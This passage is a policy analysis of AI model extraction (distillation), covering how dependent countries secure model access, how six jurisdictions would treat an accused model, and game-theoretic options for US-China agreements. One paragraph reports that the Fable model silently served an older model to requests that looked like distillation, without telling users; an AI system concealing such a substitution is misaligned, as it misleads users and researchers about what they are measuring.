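These countries gain from extraction if it gives them better free models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that developing countries are adopting open models because these models cost less and are easier to adapt to local needs. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, stresses the shortage of hardware, citing research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. A country without such chips cannot train a large model, but it can download a small one and run it on ordinary servers.

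The same countries want the best American models, which they cannot download. The loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that access could disappear, and quality can change too. The Stimson Center recounts that, at launch, when a request looked like distillation, Fable silently passed it to an older model. Anthropic apologised after researchers objected, and from 11 June it told users when this happened. If a university in Nairobi had been testing Fable in the two days before that, it might have measured the older model without knowing it.

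A government that wants dependable access therefore has a reason to help American companies prevent copying of their models, for instance by acting against local resellers. Its own businesses may depend on the copies, but using them conflicts with keeping access only if the United States makes giving up Chinese models a condition. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on technology cooperation with China in return for American chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

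Data-centre income makes the choice harder in Southeast Asia. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor overall, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each. Mustaffa quotes one anonymous former project manager who thinks up to half of the region's contracted future capacity may never be built, because operators had reserved it for Chinese clients. Others in the industry expect data centres with a wider range of customers to suffer less.

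China may also punish those who side with Washington. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, reports that on 9 September China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The threat was aimed at the United States, but China's rules on foreign sanctions can also apply to companies elsewhere that carry out American measures. Malaysia's instruction carried less risk because Megaspeed, the main firm on the list, is based in Singapore. An instruction to stop serving Alibaba would be much harder to issue.

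### Guaranteed access and reserves at home

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that what they call dependent states cannot build leading models themselves. To limit the damage when access fails, they propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their own borders, store the weights of open models and pool capacity with other countries.

The guarantees would resemble agreements on energy supply. The United States would publish its reasons for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it broke these commitments. Such an agreement might have kept the UK's AI Security Institute connected to Fable in June. But Woodward and Rogoyski's own comparison with satellite navigation suggests that guarantees can only do so much. Europe, though allied with the United States, built Galileo at great expense because no promise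 could remove the American power to switch off GPS. A promise of consultation also offers little protection when officials think they have only hours to act.

Countries also differ in bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, so it has more to withhold than Kenya does. Smaller countries could negotiate as a group, and might offer to check resellers and share evidence of extraction in return for guaranteed access. The United States needs this help because it cannot itself inspect a reseller's records in Nairobi or Singapore.

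Running a model at home is affordable for most governments. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. The Business Times put the rental price of an Nvidia B300, a recent high-end chip, at $7.19 an hour in late November. Renting 64 of them all year would cost

64 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $4 million

before staff and other costs. Ten such installations would cost about $40 million a year, which is in line with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national system. The chips would still be American and might need a US export licence, but a government that already has them can keep using them through a dispute.

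Stored weights are the best protection against a sudden cut-off, but they become outdated. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If a country lost access to new releases for a year, its stored models would then be 18 to 21 months behind the best closed ones. They would be good enough to sort documents or check ordinary code, but perhaps not to defend a power grid against attackers with newer models.

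Woodward and Rogoyski advise using two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, with an open-weight model in reserve. Extraction makes that reserve legally uncertain as well. They recommend keeping "lawfully obtained weights", but a ministry can download a model lawfully and still not know whether its maker trained it lawfully. The six Chinese companies that the US agencies accused in September all publish open-weight models, including several of the strongest available. If a ministry's Chinese supplier and its reserve model both came from accused companies, one round of US sanctions could affect both. A safer plan would include at least one open-weight model from elsewhere, such as one of Mistral's, even if it performed somewhat worse.

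Countries that pool their computing resources can build larger systems. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, though SpaceXAI's largest site already has about 550,000. Members would need to agree in advance who gets priority in an emergency, when all of them want the computers at once. They would also need a common policy on accused models, or one country's objection could stop the others from running them. Pooling does not end dependence on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

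Britain has followed much of this advice. It is spending £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms is building a national open-weight model. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading company's training cluster draws 125 to 175. Even a rich country with strong research can therefore buy a useful backup for imported models, but not an equal replacement.

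### One accused model in six jurisdictions

Kimi K3 is a realistic test of how these rules differ. The White House says Moonshot distilled it from Claude, but researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) say the evidence is lacking. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed this. The United States could therefore blacklist the company without proving extraction.

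The table assumes that a firm has downloaded a model like K3 under its maker's licence and that no court has ruled on the accusation. "Host" means running the model for customers on the firm's own computers.

| | Host it | Adapt it | Sell it to government | If the US blacklisted its maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Not to federal civilian agencies | Entity List: use can continue. Blocking sanctions: dealings with the maker stop, and use of existing copies is uncertain |
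| China | Yes, but a public service needs a registered model | Yes, with the same condition | Yes | Use continues, and a firm that dropped the maker to obey Washington could face a lawsuit |
| EU | Yes, but the maker owes a training summary | Yes, with a developer's duties above a third of the original computing | Usually, though some member states restrict Chinese AI | No EU duty to stop, but American suppliers may withdraw |
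| UK | Yes | Yes | Usually, but ministers can exclude a supplier on security grounds | No automatic UK duty to stop, with the same commercial risk |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Depends on the ministry's security review | No automatic Japanese duty to stop, with the same commercial risk |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes, as a state-backed project did with Qwen | Depends on the agency | No automatic Singaporean duty to stop, with the same commercial risk |

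The accusation alone therefore changes very little. The main exception is government sales, where officials worry mostly about security and Chinese control. The Czech government, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from its administration in 2025 because of the risk to data. A firm in Prague that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers would remove much of that risk, but might still fall under a ban on DeepSeek's products.

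American start-ups want the law to recognise this difference. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July letter from the Little Tech Association on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The association accepts stricter purchasing rules for models that a company in a hostile country operates or controls, but opposes them for published weights that an American firm hosts in the United States, unless the foreign company keeps some control or access. This approach is a sensible way to protect data, but it would do nothing to deter extraction, because the copied model would keep its customers.

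After a US blacklisting, firms in other countries could keep using their own copies of K3, but their American cloud providers and banks might refuse to support that use. EU and British laws against complying with foreign sanctions cover only certain American measures, chiefly on Cuba and Iran, so European firms could drop K3 without breaking those laws.

A company that sells in all six places may have to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Suppose a Singaporean firm saves $2 million a year by using K3 instead of an American model, and earns $10 million a year from American customers who would leave for a year if Washington sanctioned Moonshot. K3 is worth the risk only if the firm thinks the chance of sanctions in any year is below 20 per cent. The firm could instead run K3 for its Asian customers and another model for the Americans, but it would have to test and maintain two versions of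 its product.

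## Agreements between governments and what stands in their way

If governments agreed on one rule about model extraction, firms that sell in several countries would save money, and model owners could more easily trace resellers abroad. As of early December 2026, no two governments appear to have agreed on such a rule. The United States has asked other countries for help and has started a regular dialogue on AI with China, but neither side has said publicly that the dialogue covers extraction.

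### Six possible agreements

Governments could cooperate in at least six ways, which run roughly from the loosest to the tightest.

| Form | Likely members | What they would promise | How others would notice cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warnings | The US and close allies | To pass on signs of extraction and the names of suspected resellers | They mostly would not |
| Common standards with mutual recognition | States with AI developers or large cloud companies | To accept one another's customer checks | Audits, and copiers' accounts that a member's checkers had approved |
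| Trusted-partner club | The US, the rest of the G7 and invited states | The US guarantees access, and the others police resellers and data centres | Owners trace campaigns to a member's territory |
| Coordinated export controls | States that host model weights or make chips | To license the same items for the same destinations | Licence and shipping records |
| US-China pledge | The two governments | Not to support extraction, and to investigate each other's complaints | Owners' account records |
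| Treaty | Any state | To outlaw extraction by fraud and help foreign investigators | Peer review or inspections, if members accept them |

Governments commit to the least when they agree only to share warnings, because each still decides under its own law how to respond. If American officials tell Singapore that a local reseller has opened 5,000 false accounts, Singapore's police can look for fraud or do nothing. If a country reported no resellers, American officials would struggle to tell whether it had looked for any.

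Under mutual recognition, countries rely on each other's checks, and bad checks would show up in the model owners' records. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 approved accounts turn out to belong to copiers in most member countries, but the figure is 40 in one country. The others could stop accepting that country's checks until it improved them, without having to prove that anyone there had acted in bad faith.

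A club of governments can offer its members a reward and withdraw it. Japan or the Netherlands might gladly act against local resellers in return for dependable access to a model like Mythos. The bargain is weakest on the American side, because Washington cut off foreign users of Fable without warning in June 2026. If that happened again, a partner that had spent a year closing down resellers could not recover the effort.

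In September 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, but exempted shipments to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Governments could coordinate export controls on a closed model's weights in the same way, because someone has to send the file. This method suits online access poorly, since a user in Lyon can query a model in California without anything passing through customs.

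A new treaty would take years, but the Budapest Convention on cybercrime of 2001 already provides parts of one. Its members, which include the United States, Japan, Britain and most EU countries, must criminalise some kinds of computer forgery and preserve computer records when another member asks. Prosecutors could use it to secure a cloud company's logs in a case about forged identities. China has not joined. A new treaty would also need the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to agree on where to negotiate it, and they do not. In September 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the two governments announced their dialogue, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should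 be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). He also welcomed talks with Washington, so a bilateral agreement is the form both governments currently accept.

### The approach to allies

On 24 April 2026, the day after Kratsios circulated his memorandum on extraction, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing. Just Security, which relays both reports, considers this kind of diplomacy essential because many of the resellers that supply copiers work outside China, and the United States needs local help in those countries. The pending House bill on model theft would require the executive branch to write a strategy for working with allies to detect and prevent it.

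No government appears to have announced a measure against extraction in response to the warnings. Malaysia's instruction to its data centres in November came closest, but it followed a US listing over chips. Governments may still have responded privately, for example by watching particular resellers more closely.

The G7 discussed cooperation in June. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe a press conference there at which Trump administration officials and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. Chatham House reports attempts at the G7 to negotiate a scheme that would give trusted partners access to the most advanced models. Neither account includes members, a date or terms. The access scheme grew out of concern about access to hacking tools, and there is no public sign that partners would have to act against copying in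 return.

Chatham House expects such a scheme to worry the countries left outside it, which would have weaker cyber defences as well as weaker models. It also notes that the Trump administration prefers deals with one country at a time. Bilateral deals could produce much the same controls as a club, but each partner would bargain alone, and a copier could move its resellers to whichever country had accepted the lightest obligations.

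### The US-China dialogue

The dialogue began less than two weeks after American security agencies published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of extraction. On 8 September, the same day as the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", the Associated Press reported. Eight days later he told Axios that he expected the coming talks to cover "both open and closed weight models", an agenda broad enough to include extraction. He wanted to avoid shared risks and a split between the two countries' AI systems.

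At a meeting in New York on 20 September with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence, without details. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same senior officials therefore handle both AI and tariffs, which makes it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

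During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

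The November talks focused on AI safety. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that at the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

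Extraction is not among the AI commitments that Stan and Berkowitz quote from the White House fact sheet, or among those in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the September agreement. This is good evidence that the US and Chinese governments agreed nothing on extraction, but weaker evidence that nobody raised it, because governments often leave failed complaints out of their public accounts. China's foreign ministry published only one page on the September summit, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found the page light on detail.

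The incident channel would be an awkward place to complain about extraction. Both governments have reason to want a warning that an AI system has escaped control or attacked a power grid. But a message that Moonshot is copying Claude is an accusation, and China's government has already called such accusations unfounded. A campaign to extract hacking skills might count as a national security threat, but one to extract a model's ability to summarise contracts probably would not.

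The channel could still help indirectly. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Officials who already speak every few months could add extraction to their agenda without calling a special meeting. The two countries' leaders expect to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

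The nearest precedent for a US-China pledge dates from September 2015, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The two countries also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline for complaints.

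The United States had already put pressure on China with evidence and threats. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five named Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama created a power to sanction commercial hackers, and that August officials told the press they were preparing to use it. Shortly before Xi's visit, China sent a senior security official to Washington to settle the terms.

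Commercial hacking from China did fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that breaches by the Chinese groups it tracked had dropped by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the army and the public exposure of Chinese hackers. The remaining groups may also have become harder to detect.

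The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, said China was well outside the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to lose from another dispute.

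A similar pledge on extraction would be weaker if it reused the 2015 wording, because a government that knows about copying and does nothing has not necessarily conducted or supported it. The security agencies allege only that China's government was probably aware of the copying. The pledge would need a further duty, such as investigating a complaint within 60 days and reporting the result. China's government would probably want the same duty to apply to complaints about American companies.

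### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. It had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China or Israel. The members decide by consensus, and each then writes its own law. In December 2013 they added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

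The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and then either extract data or change how a program runs. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate it, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself to spare ordinary researchers, but a researcher who finds a flaw often has to write code that exploits it and explain to others how the code works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

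When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in May 2015, it received over 260 comments, most of them critical. Security companies warned that an engineer in Texas might need a licence before telling a colleague in Germany about a dangerous flaw. The computer maker HP withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. Commerce abandoned its draft, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other members, which in 2017 exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

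European countries had applied the controls much earlier, with mixed results. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former executives of FinFisher, a German spyware company, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The controls therefore allowed prosecutors to act against at least one of the companies that had prompted them, but companies in countries outside the arrangement could still sell.

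A control on extraction could repeat the Wassenaar members' mistake of drafting too broadly. If governments restricted "systems for querying an AI model at scale and storing its answers", the rule would cover copiers, but also laboratories that compare models and companies that test their own chatbots before launch. The drafters would do better to consult those users before agreeing on the text. The Wassenaar members took four years to correct theirs because every member had to consent to any change.

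### When governments want different rules

Two tables can show why some disagreements are easier to settle than others. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives the result for the United States first.

Suppose the United States and the EU both want a common rule, but the United States wants breaking a model owner's terms to count as an attack, while the EU wants to count only extraction that involves deception. If they adopt different rules, companies face conflicting duties and neither government gains anything.

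| | EU adopts the broad rule | EU adopts the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| **US adopts the broad rule** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US adopts the narrow rule** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Once the EU and the United States have adopted the same rule, neither gains by leaving it. If the EU abandons the broad rule while the United States keeps it, the EU's result falls from 2 to 0. The agreement therefore needs no inspectors or penalties to keep both sides in it.

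Reaching it can still be hard, because each side may hold out for its favourite. Let p be the chance that the United States insists on the broad rule. The EU can expect 2p if it accepts that rule and 4(1 − p) if it insists on the narrow one. These are equal when p is 2/3, and by the same reasoning the EU also insists on its own rule two-thirds of the time. They end up with a common rule only when exactly one of them gives way, which happens with a chance of

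2 × (2/3 × 1/3) = 4/9

Each side then gets 4/3 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by simply accepting the other's rule.

A standards body can end this kind of stand-off by publishing one text that both sides can adopt. A government can also end it by moving first. If the EU has already passed the narrow rule and clearly will not repeal it, the United States does best to adopt the same rule. A concession in return could make agreement easier, for instance if the EU adopted the American definition in exchange for guaranteed access to American models.

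### When one side gains from copying

The dispute between the United States and China has a different structure. Suppose Chinese companies gain 5 from copying American models and American companies lose 6. American companies copy little from Chinese models, so the United States gains 1 from that copying and China loses 1. Each government can either stop its own companies from copying or tolerate it.

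| | China stops copying | China tolerates copying |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops copying** | 0, 0 | −6, 5 |
| **US tolerates copying** | 1, −1 | −5, 4 |

China does better by tolerating copying whatever the United States does, getting 5 instead of 0 or 4 instead of −1. The United States also does slightly better by tolerating its own companies' copying. Both therefore tolerate it (the bottom right-hand cell), and China prefers that result to one in which both stop. Even a perfectly drafted standard would not change these payoffs. China could help write it, sign it and then not enforce it.

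A side payment from the United States to China could change the outcome. If both governments stopped the copying, the United States would improve from −5 to 0 and China would fall from 4 to 0. A payment between 4 and 5 a year, such as 4.5, would therefore leave both slightly better off. American politicians would resist paying to end what they call theft, and other countries might start copying in the hope of a similar offer.

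The payment would also have to come in instalments. If China took the money and secretly let its companies continue, it would gain an extra 5 a year until the Americans noticed, then lose the deal and fall from 4.5 to 4 a year. If the cheating went unnoticed for a year, China would gain 5, and losing 0.5 a year would take ten years to cancel that out. If the Americans noticed within a month, China would gain about 0.4 and lose as much within ten months. A deal that leaves China only slightly better off therefore depends on detecting cheating quickly.

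Paying China to stop copying would not work if the United States lost less from the copying than China gained. If the American loss were 3, for example, stopping all copying would be worth only 2 to the United States, while China would still demand more than 4. It would then make more sense for Chinese developers to pay American ones for a licence to distil their models. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because there is little public evidence on how much extraction helps copiers.

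A threat can have the same effect as a payment by making it worse for China to refuse a deal. With a penalty worth 5 for copying, China would get −1 from tolerating copying and 0 from a deal in which both sides stopped. The American threat of sanctions in 2015 probably had some effect of this kind. A similar threat is less convincing in 2026, after the US government has repeatedly held back from blacklisting Chinese AI companies.

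The payoffs in the table would change more if Chinese companies owned as many valuable closed models as American ones. Each country might then gain 5 from copying the other and lose 6 from being copied. Both would get −1 if they tolerated copying and 0 if they stopped it, so both would have a reason to negotiate. Each would still be tempted to cheat, but the threat that the other would resume copying could deter it. The United States went through a similar change over books. It gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, by which time American writers and publishers were complaining about competition from cheap reprints of British novels. China's interests may already be shifting as some of its developers close their models.

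### Definition and attribution

An agreement with China would need a definition of extraction that both governments could apply to their own companies. It could forbid developers from training a model on answers they obtained from another company's model under a false identity, or after its owner had excluded them in writing. This would not cover a student who gives her real name, or a laboratory that buys a reseller's old logs, unless the text extends to buyers who know how the seller got them. The exclusion clause raises a political problem because Anthropic excludes all Chinese-owned companies, so Beijing would be agreeing to enforce an American company's ban on Chinese customers.

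The two governments could avoid this by limiting the rule to the use of false identities and asking American developers to sell to some Chinese customers under supervision. That would be another kind of side payment, since Chinese companies would gain lawful access to models they can now use only through resellers.

Attribution is harder than it was in 2015, when American prosecutors could point to an indictment that named officers and dates. The agencies' advisory of September 2026 includes few of the underlying records. Giving China the full account data might enable an investigation, but it would also show the suspects how Anthropic caught them. A small panel of engineers from countries that both governments trust could examine the records in confidence and report only whether the records support the complaint. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to cooperate, since the records are theirs.

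### Checking compliance

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for preventing dangerous training runs that separates three tasks: setting the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. The paper argues that people ignore rules that aren't enforced, that enforcement without verification encourages hidden evasion, and that inspectors need clear rules to check against. The system works through chips, which governments can count and trace.

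Inspectors checking compliance with an agreement on extraction would have little to count. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers needs so little computing power that it would not stand out in a register of large training runs. Inspectors would have to examine the training data, and a laboratory could show them a copy with the teacher's answers removed. They could also test the finished model for traces of those answers, but such tests cannot show how the answers reached the model.

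American companies' records show only the copying campaigns they detect. Suppose they detect eight of ten campaigns in the year before a pledge and four campaigns in the year after. Copying may have halved, or the copiers may have become better at hiding. FireEye's 2016 figures left the same doubt. The companies could reduce it by regularly hiring outside testers to imitate copiers. If they still caught eight in ten of the testers' campaigns, copying would probably have fallen, provided the testers knew the copiers' latest methods.

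### Published weights

A pledge would also have to deal with existing copies. Just Security cites an analysis in which the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through published techniques and open-weight releases. A company could therefore keep the pledge and still benefit from another company's earlier copying.

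Negotiators could set a cut-off date and exempt every model published before it. This would reassure countries whose hospitals and ministries already use these models, and governments would not have to trace which models' outputs were used to train thousands of derivatives. The date should be no later than the day the governments announce their talks, because a later one would encourage laboratories to extract and publish as much as they could before it arrived. American developers would have to accept the loss of whatever copiers had already taken.

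For models published later, governments could penalise the laboratory but let people who downloaded the weights in good faith keep using them. Dependent states would find this much easier to accept than a duty to delete software. The penalty would have to fall on the laboratory's later business, because nobody could recall the published model.

### Chip controls as threat and payment

Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in exchange for restraint. In September, negotiators kept export controls out of the AI talks. This may have helped them agree on an incident channel, but it also removed the most likely concession in exchange for an agreement on extraction. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026)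 reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the meeting.

Not every chip would be a strong incentive for China. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, but Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for it. Access to overseas computers seems to be a stronger incentive, judging by the delays that Moonshot reportedly expects without it. Commerce could license a laboratory to use overseas computers for a few months at a time, on condition that it closed its false accounts and let an auditor inspect its training data. This would provide both the staged benefits and some of the verification that a deal needs.

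The chips might do the United States too much harm. More computing power would help a Chinese laboratory with everything it does, including work for the army, whereas ending extraction would remove only one source of help. If officials judged that the harm would exceed the 5 that the United States gains in the table, they would be right to refuse.

Tighter chip controls can also raise the payment needed for a deal on extraction. A laboratory with fewer chips has more reason to use a teacher model's answers. Suppose the shortage raises China's gain from copying from 5 to 7. When both governments tolerate copying, China now gets 6, so it would demand a payment of more than 6 to stop. China's stopping is still worth only 5 to the United States, so no payment would satisfy both.
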